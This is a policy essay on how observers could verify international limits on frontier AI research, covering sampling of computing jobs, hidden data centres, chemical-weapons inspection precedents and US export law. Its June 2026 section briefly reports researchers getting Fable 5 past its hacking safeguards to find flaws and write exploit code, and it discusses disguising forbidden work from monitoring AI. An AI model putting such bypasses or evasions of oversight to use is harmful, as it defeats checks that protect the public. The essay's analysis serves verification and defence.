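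Of the changes an observer might notice, the absence of staff takes the least technical knowledge to spot. Several good engineers might stop submitting code in the same month, or stop coming to lunch. They may have left for a competitor or joined a confidential commercial project, so their absence proves nothing, but it gives her a reason to ask where they went. METR could ask such questions in about 15 interviews with key staff, though the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics.

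### How much would random checks find?

Suppose a laboratory runs 20,000 computing jobs a day and 40 of them belong to a forbidden project (these figures are invented). Observers have time to open 200 jobs a day and choose them at random. Each job they open has a 0.2 per cent chance of being forbidden, so the chance that a day's sample includes at least one forbidden job is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent. Over a week they open 1,400 jobs, and the chance rises to about 94 per cent.

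This assumes that the observers recognise every forbidden job they open. If they recognise only one in five, their weekly chance of catching the project falls to about 43 per cent, but their chance of catching it within four weeks would still be about 89 per cent.

Even that may be too optimistic, because it treats every job as a fresh chance to spot the violation. The jobs in one project are likely to resemble each other, so an observer who does not understand one may not understand the next. Suppose she has a one-in-five chance of being able to recognise the project's disguise. Her chance of spotting the violation in a week is then about 19 per cent. Opening more jobs could not raise it above 20 per cent, so more expertise would help her much more than extra time.

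The observers would also raise false alarms, about 14 a week if they wrongly suspected 1 per cent of innocent jobs. At the one-in-five rate, they would find a real violation about once every two weeks, or one for around every 25 false alarms. The host would soon complain, and the observers' own government might start ignoring the alarms.

Choussat and Khoja suggest opening the largest jobs first. Observers who did this would almost certainly notice a large, openly scheduled training run, but it would rarely lead them to a project made up of small jobs. A sensible team would probably open all the largest jobs and a random sample of the rest.

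If the forbidden work runs at an undeclared site, observers cannot find it by sampling the laboratory's schedule. A clean sample therefore shows only that they found no violation among the jobs on the list.

### What would stay out of sight

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research. A government could use one to test ideas and to run AI models that do research. A resident observer could not see it from her desk, but she might notice that researchers had disappeared or that a new method had appeared with no record of its development.

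A project may also be very small. An earlier study that Scher cites found that about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had taken less computing power than eight H100s could provide, or about a billion trillion operations. Eight H100s would take about a day and a half to do that at the efficiency that MIRI's draft agreement assumes. The draft would not require anyone to report a training run until it reached ten times that total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

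A secret team could learn only so much from small experiments, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. The team would eventually want a much larger cluster, and the biggest clusters would be under observation. Scher therefore thinks it especially valuable to check the methods used in training on declared clusters, where inspectors might catch the host trying to use a discovery they had missed.

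Even without deception, the volume of material inside the declared laboratory is a problem for observers. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When six METR staff later received access close to an employee's, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warned that they would spend most of their time keeping up. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is right if an audit means reading everything. METR's earlier assessment answered one important question with fewer people, but METR knew what it was looking for and had the company's help.

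Hiring more inspectors would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. A good inspector who left to work for a laboratory would take her knowledge of those methods there.

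AI agents may soon do research faster than people can read about it. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, but with signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. At present the engineer can ask the person who designed an experiment why he wanted it, but if agents design, run and discard a thousand experiments overnight, there may be no such person to ask. Fist and colleagues consider the possibility that AI abilities could jump every week, or even every day. An inspector's monthly report would then describe models that the laboratory had already replaced.

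Almost everything she reads also comes from the host. The laboratory decides what its systems record and who can see those records, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information from METR as too sensitive. Anthropic also gave METR free access to AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. This was probably harmless in a voluntary study, and METR could check the results. An inspector from a rival state would have less reason to trust the host's AI.

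### Ways to fill the gaps

Chip accounting is the best way to check for hidden jobs at a declared site. The host lists the work its chips have done, and inspectors check the list and compare the total with the most the chips could have done. If inspectors can account for almost every hour of chip time, too little is left for a large forbidden run.

Small gaps matter here, as they do for missing chips. If a data centre has 100,000 H100s and the inspectors' measurements are accurate to within 1 per cent, the work of 1,000 chips could go unnoticed. Those chips could reach the draft agreement's limit for a training run in about 12 days. Baker and colleagues accept that outside sensors suit cases where a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm. Better precision might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every AI chip.

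Accounting at declared sites also cannot detect chips held elsewhere. To find those, inspectors need the production and sales records in Choussat and Khoja's plan, followed by visits to suspicious buildings. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such visits are possible with today's methods but take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on continuous data, such as electricity use and chip exports, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. This order seems sensible for finding a hidden site, but it would be less useful for judging what researchers do inside a known one.

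Interviews and whistleblowers can provide information about places that no sensor covers, because people have to build, supply and staff them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing a secret in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. With 20 people it would be 18 per cent, and a government would choose those 20 for their loyalty.

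Automation would help such a government, since AI agents could replace many of the potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI agents that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. Someone could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would be witnesses too.

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. He suggests copying an American financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money alone may not persuade someone to expose a state secret. Baker and colleagues recommend that employees meet inspectors regularly in person, which makes it harder for a host to silence them, and a resident observer could hold such meetings. If the laboratory required everyone to spend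 ten minutes alone with her each month, an informant's visit would look like any other, and she might learn more from it than from a year of logs.

Trusted AI systems could handle the volume of jobs. Suppose an AI system reads all 20,000 jobs in the invented laboratory and is no better than the human observers, catching one forbidden job in five and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of innocent ones. Each day it would flag about 208 jobs for the observers to open, nearly the same workload as before. Eight of those would be forbidden, whereas a daily random sample of 200 would include a forbidden job only about once every two or three days. If the observers still recognised one in five of the forbidden jobs they opened, they would have about an 83 per cent chance of catching the project in a day.

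That figure again assumes that mistakes are independent. A disguise that fooled the observers might well fool the AI too, and the host could test its disguises if it had a copy of the AI. Scher adds that inspectors would need proof that the AI had reviewed everything it was supposed to and that nobody had manipulated the AI. A jointly built reader, like the joint testing system that Scher and Thiergart suggest, might be acceptable to both governments, but it is unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough.

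### Could she check a promise without learning how to copy the work?

Some facts would help a rival government check whether a promise was being kept but would teach it very little about building a model. They include the total computing power used in a training run, the number of models in training and the number of hours agents worked without supervision.

The model weights are at the other extreme because they would directly help a rival. So would training data, the code for a new method, and a log of failed experiments, which could save the rival months of repeating them. The engineer rarely needs to take any of this home to show that a training run was too large.

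The two kinds of knowledge are much harder to keep apart when the promise concerns the research itself. To decide whether a training method is new, an inspector has to understand it. Scher notes that valuable secrets about algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge. If an inspector can explain one in a few sentences, searching her bag on the way out won't protect it. Limits on post-training raise the same difficulty, because the training data that show which abilities a laboratory is trying to improve also show how.

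Anthropic and METR ran into this problem even though no rival state was involved. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before publication. Readers can see METR's estimate that progress had doubled, but they have to trust METR for much of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that explaining exactly what was behind the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

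Redaction would not solve the problem if the reader were the Chinese government. It might accept a bare conclusion from an inspector it had chosen, but she would still have read the evidence and could describe it when she got home. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI auditor's memory can be wiped, unlike a person's. They also suggest limiting what human auditors receive, in the strictest case to a single yes or no on whether the host has complied. This would protect the host's methods quite well, but the inspector could not follow up an odd result and would have to trust whatever system produced the answer.

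## How do chemical weapons inspectors protect company secrets?

Since 1997, chemical weapons inspectors have had to establish whether a factory is making or diverting material for weapons, but they are not supposed to learn how the company makes its products. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body that checks whether states are complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's 193 members include the United States and China, so both countries already let international inspectors into private companies. China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

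### A visit to a factory

Suppose a company in Ohio makes 50 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol. Ink makers use it as a solvent, but it is also one chemical step away from mustard gas.

The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains thiodiglycol and other chemicals with modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Inspectors also visit plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because a company could convert some of that equipment to make weapons.

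Each year the Ohio company declares how much thiodiglycol it made, in which building and for what purpose. Under the convention's verification rules, a site that makes more than 10 tonnes of it in a year is open to inspection. The OPCW picks a date that the company cannot predict. At least 48 hours before the inspectors arrive, it sends the US government their names and the address of the site. An office of the US Commerce Department then hosts and escorts them under federal regulations (*15 C.F.R. Part 716*).

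At the plant, company staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours. The inspectors then walk through the building, looking at storage tanks, pipes, waste and the outside of the reaction vessels. They compare the company's records with its declaration to check that no thiodiglycol is missing. They can question employees only with an official of the host government present. The hosts take any photographs the inspectors want, and plant staff usually draw any samples while the inspectors watch. The host can keep a duplicate of each sample. The inspectors test the samples for listed chemicals that the company did not declare. They must finish within 96 hours unless the host agrees to more, and their report can contain only facts relevant to compliance.

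The limits are tighter for less dangerous plants. The inspection figures come from the OPCW (2025). An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day.

| Class of plant | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Inspections in 2024 | Average inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours (72 for a first visit) | No fixed limit | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 42 | 18 |
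| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 120 hours | 24 hours | 137 | 8 |

That makes 200 inspections in the year. Member states have agreed to return to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. About 5,000 sites worldwide are subject to inspection, so at 200 a year the average site would be inspected once every 25 years. The OPCW visits the riskier ones much more often.

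Inspectors visit an especially small share of sites in countries with large chemical industries. The convention limits annual visits to a country's Schedule 3 and other chemical plants to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country reaches the limit of 20 when it has 340 sites, but one with 1,000 sites still gets at most 20 visits, so a typical site there has about a 2 per cent chance of a visit in any year. Inspectors could visit every frontier AI laboratory because there are so few.

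### What a company can keep covered

Managed access is a set of rules that lets the host of an inspection hide unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The host can put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. At a large site, it can let the inspectors enter only a given share of the buildings, which they choose at random.

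In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is harmless. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The Ohio company would also normally have a facility agreement, which its government and the OPCW negotiate after the first inspection. The agreement sets out which areas the inspectors can enter, which records they can read and how they can take samples, so that these don't have to be argued over at every later visit. Schedule 3 and other chemical plants get an agreement only if the host government asks for one.

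A separate part of the convention, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, covers what happens to the information afterwards. Inspectors can ask only for what they need and cannot make notes on anything irrelevant. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant can be kept locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but their duty not to disclose has no end date. According to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), the organisation considers the damage that disclosure could do to a company when it decides how closely to guard information.

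The OPCW takes confidentiality seriously. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked not to be named, and the OPCW's annual report still calls it only "a State Party". Most specialists believe it is South Korea.

A government can also reject inspectors by name. It has 30 days to object to anyone on the OPCW's list and does not have to give a reason. It can object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and the government cannot remove anyone from a team once it has received notice of a visit. If a government rejects so many people that the OPCW cannot do its work, the director-general can take the matter to the organisation's council. States under nuclear inspection have used a similar right to keep out experienced inspectors.

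These protections would be hard to combine with the job of the Chinese engineer at the American laboratory. OPCW inspectors may not tell any government, including their own, what they learned in a factory. Other states receive the declarations and general reports on inspection results. A government that trusted the OPCW might accept this, but one that feared a breakout would want to hear from its own observer.

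### America's conditions

The United States attached further conditions when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors can normally send samples to outside laboratories, at least two of which must analyse them. But the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which the *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* explain to American companies, prevents samples collected in the United States from going to a foreign laboratory. A government that suspected an American factory would therefore have to rely on American laboratories to analyse the samples.

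The president can also refuse an inspection that he thinks may threaten national security. The convention contains no such general right of refusal, though it lets a host protect its security through managed access, as long as the host doesn't use this to conceal a violation. No president is publicly known to have used the power. If a company refuses entry, the government needs a warrant.

Similar conditions in an AI agreement could cause more trouble. A president who had decided on a breakout would have a strong incentive to declare that a Chinese inspection threatened national security, and China would probably insist on the same exemption.

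### Have any secrets leaked?

In more than 25 years of routine OPCW inspections, there has been no well-documented public case of one leaking a company's trade secrets. This is encouraging, but a company that lost a secret might keep quiet about it, or might never discover how a competitor obtained it.

The OPCW has had other leaks. In 2019, internal documents from its investigation of a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria, became public, and an inquiry found that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. In 2018, Dutch intelligence caught Russian officers in a hotel car park next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Keeping plans at the factory leaves less to steal at the headquarters. But it doesn't protect against an inspector who is a spy, and American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq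 to gather intelligence in the 1990s.

The remedies after a leak are limited. The OPCW's director-general can discipline staff and, in a serious case, lift their immunity from prosecution, but the OPCW itself is not liable for what they disclose. A chemical company might survive the loss of one recipe, but an AI laboratory whose model weights leaked could lose most of its lead, and punishing the inspector would not restore it.

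### Living at the destruction plants

Inspection of the plants where states destroyed their declared chemical weapons is a closer precedent for resident observers. Rotating teams of OPCW inspectors stayed at these plants throughout each period of destruction.

The OPCW had to send the host a draft inspection plan at least 270 days before destruction began and make a first visit a month later. Inspectors returned at least 60 days before the start to install and test their instruments. During destruction, the host had to tell the inspectors about every shipment at least four hours before it left the storage site. The inspectors checked the shipment when it arrived, tagged munitions for sampling, and monitored the destruction of the chemical and the mutilation of the metal parts. They had unimpeded access to every part of the plant and chose what to inspect under a plan that the host and the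 OPCW's council had approved.

The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons, the last declared stocks, in July 2023. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category of chemical weapons from eight countries. In 2024 its inspectors visited the Kentucky plant four times to watch the disposal of leftover waste, but they no longer needed to live nearby.

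Hosts could tolerate this much access because they had already decided to give up the weapons. The plants existed to destroy them, and their owners wanted credit for doing so. An AI laboratory, by contrast, is full of work that its owner wants to keep. The nearest equivalent would be a site where a state was dismantling AI chips under an agreement. Foreign engineers could watch that without learning how to train a model. They could not verify the destruction of a model in the same way, because the host could keep a copy elsewhere.

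Continuous presence also did not reveal weapons that a state had failed to declare. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017. Less than six months later, Britain accused it of using the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury, an accusation Russia denies.

Inspectors who live in a country can still be too far from a site to see what happens there. The OPCW re-established a continuous presence in Damascus in October 2025, after the fall of the Assad regime. Chemical weapons experts from that regime had told it about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and it asked the new authorities to keep them there. When its team reached the base on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on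 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. This may have been confusion rather than concealment, since the new government was cooperating in other ways, but an inspector living at the base could have seen the cylinders being removed.

### The search that nobody requests

The convention also lets one member state demand a search of any site in another, which is called a challenge inspection. The OPCW's council can stop the search only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state therefore cannot block it alone, whereas it could under MIRI's draft agreement for AI. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

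The main reason is probably the political risk to the accuser. It has to name the site and explain its suspicion, which could expose a spy or show how good its satellites are. If inspectors then find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused can claim innocence. The accused might also demand a search in return. Governments have been able to use milder methods, such as private consultations and visits that the host requests.

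The search might also come too late. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let it into the site, so the delay can reach five days. Inspectors can examine commercial vehicles leaving in the meantime, but not people or their private cars. Chemical evidence can survive this delay. Samples from an undeclared site in Syria showed signs of nerve agents almost a year after the regime fell. But someone at an AI laboratory could delete a log in minutes and carry the model's weights out on a drive in their pocket.

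No citizen of the accusing or accused state can serve on the inspection team, but the accuser can send an observer. The observer can join the team at the edge of the site, make recommendations and stay in contact with their embassy, but the host decides how much of the inside they see. The host can also refuse the observer, though the team records the refusal in its report. On paper, this is about as close as the convention comes to letting a rival's representative into a secret site.

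The OPCW's staff cannot start a challenge inspection themselves. In March 2026, the director-general told member states that his staff also had no authority to act on their own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan. A resident observer has an advantage because she is already inside, and no government has to make a public accusation to send her.

### Managed access in an AI laboratory

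Chemical weapons inspectors know what they are looking for before they arrive. Sarin, for example, has a known structure, so an instrument can detect it without anyone explaining the rest of the factory's chemistry. This kind of inspection would work fairly well for a limit on the computing power used in training, but not for a limit on research, because the method an inspector has to judge may itself be the secret.

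Some of the protections chemical companies use would also make inspections of an AI laboratory ineffective. When a chemical company logs off its computers, an inspector can still examine the tanks and pipes, but most of what she needs to inspect at an AI laboratory is on the computers.

No governments have agreed managed-access rules for AI, but the chemical ones suggest what they could look like:

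| Material | What the host could allow | What would remain unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Inspectors read randomly chosen files in a closed room, or an agreed program searches all the code for listed methods | New methods, and whether the laboratory ran different code |
| Model weights | The file stays in the laboratory; inspectors record a digital fingerprint and send test questions through the host's staff | Other copies, and abilities that the tests fail to reveal |
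| Logs | Inspectors see chip numbers, times and total computing power, then open a random selection of jobs in full | The purpose of unopened jobs, and work that nobody logged |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so inspectors could leave the model on site and still confirm on a later visit that it was the same one.

Letting inspectors read only a random sample of the code would protect most of it, but they could miss a forbidden method. If the method occupied five files and the inspectors read a random tenth of all files, they would open at least one of the five only about 41 per cent of the time, and they would still have to recognise what they were reading.

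An agreed list of forbidden methods would help them but would soon be out of date. The convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone uses it to poison people, whether or not it is on a schedule. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from epibatidine, a frog toxin not on any schedule. An inspector whose instrument reported only listed chemicals would have missed it. Member states first added chemicals to the schedules in 2019, 22 years after the convention came into force.

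AI researchers find new methods far more often than that. A laboratory would also have to describe a new method before governments could ban it, and a rival might be able to copy the method from the description.

Washington would need an office to run such visits, as the Commerce Department does for chemical plants. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how the United States enforces security rules in the nuclear, chemical and other industries, and one of the options it outlines could be a starting point. Congress would create an institute inside the Commerce Department that could inspect AI developers in person and suspend their operations. The institute's purpose would be to protect American models from theft, so its staff would probably want at first to keep the Chinese engineer out. But they would know which parts of a laboratory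 most needed covering if the government decided to let her in.

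## Do export controls and security clearances allow foreign observers?

American export law allows foreign observers in AI laboratories, though they may need a licence, depending on their nationality and what they see. The Commerce Department can also impose new restrictions in a single evening, as it did in June 2026. Security clearances are a smaller obstacle because most work at private AI companies is unclassified.

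### Showing as a form of export

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with possible military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them. Under the "deemed export" rule, if a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the release counts as an export to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the building.

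Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the rules, excludes published information and the results of fundamental research. The Commerce Department keeps a list of what it controls, and technology that is covered by the rules but not on the list usually needs no licence.

The US export control list covers advanced chips in detail but has no entry for model weights. The Biden administration tried to add one through a rule issued in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. An observer might therefore need a licence to read a laboratory's chip designs but not to read the code that trains its models.

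A release can be visual or verbal, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *§ 734.15*. Controlled source code would be released to the Chinese engineer at the American laboratory if she read it on a screen or if a colleague explained it to her over lunch. Walking past a rack of chips would probably not count, because a brief look reveals little about how they work.

A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. Foreign governments and international organisations count too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, someone with ties to several countries is normally treated as belonging to the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian.

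The company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign observer if sending it to the observer's home country would require one and no exception applies. Each application covers one person, so a team of 30, the number allowed at Votkinsk, would need 30 applications. The company submits the observer's résumé and a letter explaining what the observer will do, and it must keep the observer away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision.

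Even if the engineer had a licence to read controlled code, describing it in her reports to Beijing would be a separate export, in the ordinary sense of the word. An American citizen whom Beijing hired for the job could read the code without a licence but would face the same restriction when reporting to Beijing. Probably neither would need a licence to report only totals, such as the number of chips in use or the computing power of a training run.

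### What a technology control plan contains

Companies that employ foreign nationals often need a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who can see what. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects it to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

A plan for the Chinese engineer might list the rooms her badge opens, block her from files on chip design and specify what her colleagues can discuss with her. Just Security recommends that laboratories also record employees' questions to internal models and the answers, since a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. This would be sensible for an employee but awkward for an observer, because the host could read her questions and work out what she suspected.

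### Stricter rules for weapons

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and technical data about them. The regulations count every citizenship a person has ever held, so the engineer who became Canadian would still be treated as Chinese. The department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

These rules don't cover most of a laboratory's work, but testing a model's knowledge of weapons might produce technical data that they do cover, and the laboratory cannot always tell beforehand whether it will. Just Security therefore expects some companies to exclude certain employees from tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The results of those tests would matter to a rival government trying to judge how dangerous a new model was. The engineer could perhaps see the test scores without the model's answers.

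### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one.

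The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either of two models to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered its own foreign employees, including those in the United States.

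Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The order's wording also covered allied officials. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but any of its staff who were foreign persons would now have needed an American licence to use the model.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

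By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to report serious ways to bypass their safeguards.

An order like this could cut off the Chinese engineer from a laboratory's newest models on the evening it arrived, without mentioning her or accusing her of anything. Anthropic had to disable the models for all its customers because it could not tell which of them were foreign. But everyone at the laboratory would know who the observer was, so it could shut her out while research continued.

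The June order would not have removed her completely, because it applied to two models and not to the building or the computing schedule. She might still have seen whether a large training run was under way. But a later letter could easily cover source code or internal logs.

### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick gave two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce Department regulation lets the department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. These letters take effect immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

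The second ground was hard to reconcile with a worldwide order. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, found no precedent for using rules on military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreign person.

It was also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who types a question into Fable never sees its weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

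The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a controlled release, even if the government points out that a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers.

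Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government's authority was at least plausible. Some of the model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for something already on the export control list, such as equipment for cyberattacks. He doubts that this would justify banning all foreign use unless Anthropic's filters were failing to stop dangerous answers.

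No court settled these questions. Legion, an American legal software company, sued the government on 23 June because its Canadian developers had lost access to Fable. It argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 act allowed. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion dropped the case soon after the controls ended.

These arguments would be weaker for an observer than for Legion, because she would be reading source code and perhaps handling weights, which are much closer to the ordinary meaning of released technology than a customer's conversation with a chatbot. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual law on court review of agencies. A laboratory that wanted to keep its observer would therefore have few ways to challenge the order, and even a successful case could take longer than a breakout.

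### Foreign employees

Frontier laboratories already depend heavily on people from abroad. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that Just Security cites. The figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied overseas, so the share who are legally foreign persons must be lower.

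Many of these researchers come from China. MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent, found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS 2024 earned their first degree there. Earlier in 2026, American officials considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but AI companies objected and the June executive order on AI did not include the ban.

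Like an exchange scientist, a Chinese researcher employed by a laboratory is not there to report to her government. She has promised to keep the laboratory's secrets, and she could lose her job and go to prison if she sent reports to Beijing. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, anyone who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison. An observer, by contrast, would report openly and with the host's permission.

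### Clearances and government laboratories

An American security clearance is normally available only to citizens. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton issued in 1995, allows limited access for foreigners with special expertise when an agency has a compelling reason. The government must be able to investigate the previous ten years of the person's life and can show them only what it is willing to release to their country.

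Federal rules let companies with classified contracts seek a limited access authorisation for a foreign citizen. It goes no higher than Secret, covers only the work for which the company needs the person, and excludes nuclear weapons data and most intelligence. The company must also show that no suitable American is readily available. An observer could not pass this test, because her job requires someone whom the rival government trusts.

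An observer without a clearance could still do a great deal in the unclassified parts of a laboratory, but could not follow research that moved into a classified programme.

The Department of Energy has separate rules for foreigners at its laboratories. Even for unclassified work, a site must review the visitor and the subject matter before granting access to its buildings or computers. Since April 2025, a statute has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of the nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, though the energy secretary can waive the ban. These rules do not apply at Anthropic's or OpenAI's own offices, but they could apply to observers if the US government moved frontier AI training to a weapons laboratory.

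In early June 2026, a week before the first letter to Anthropic, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, and listed personnel vetting as one way to do so.

Government help with background checks could make it easier for companies to employ foreigners. In California, where most frontier laboratories have their headquarters, an employer who pays an outside firm for certain background reports must let the candidate request a copy, which discourages employers from investigating possible links with foreign intelligence. Under the memorandum, the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and tell the laboratory only whether it recommended access.

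Ordinary vetting would not work for an inspector from a rival state. Investigators ask about regular travel to certain countries and contacts with their officials, and the Chinese engineer's job would require both. Her hosts would need to check other things, perhaps whether she had the skills she claimed and whether she had previously worked for an intelligence service.

### What each candidate would need

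All three candidates would need visas and a laboratory that was willing or legally required to admit them. Their other requirements differ.

| Candidate | Listed civilian technology | Weapons data | Classified material |
|---|---|---|---|
| British official | Often no licence, or an exception | A licence, or an exemption in force since 2024 for approved British users | Possible with a British clearance, if Washington agrees to share the material |
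| Chinese inspector | A licence for most advanced technology, with no general exception | Refused as a matter of policy | Practically none |
| International civil servant | Depends on her latest citizenship or permanent residence | Depends on every citizenship she has held | Only what Washington will release to her organisation and her country |

The British official could probably start within months. Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear secrets since Congress relaxed the McMahon Act, and their governments already recognise each other's clearances. But the June order shows that even an ally can lose access to a new model without warning.

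The laboratory would first have to separate controlled material from uncontrolled material. The Chinese inspector could see the uncontrolled material, but the Commerce Department would need to license her access to the rest. The State Department would have to make an exception to its policy on weapons data or keep that data from her. She would probably also want diplomatic immunity, as the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna had, so that she could not be tried for espionage over a dispute about her notes.

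Under export law, the third candidate's own nationality would still matter, even if they worked for an international body. If the organisation sent a Brazilian and a Chinese citizen to the same American laboratory, the laboratory might need a licence for only one of them. Sending their findings to the organisation's headquarters abroad could be a further export. No international body yet has the right to inspect AI laboratories.

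### Could a treaty override the barriers?

A president could remove many of the barriers without an act of Congress. The Commerce Department writes its own export regulations and could create an exception for named inspectors. It already has one that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OPCW receive certain equipment and software for official inspections. The weapons rules are harder to change for China because Congress imposed sanctions after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but the president can lift these by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest.

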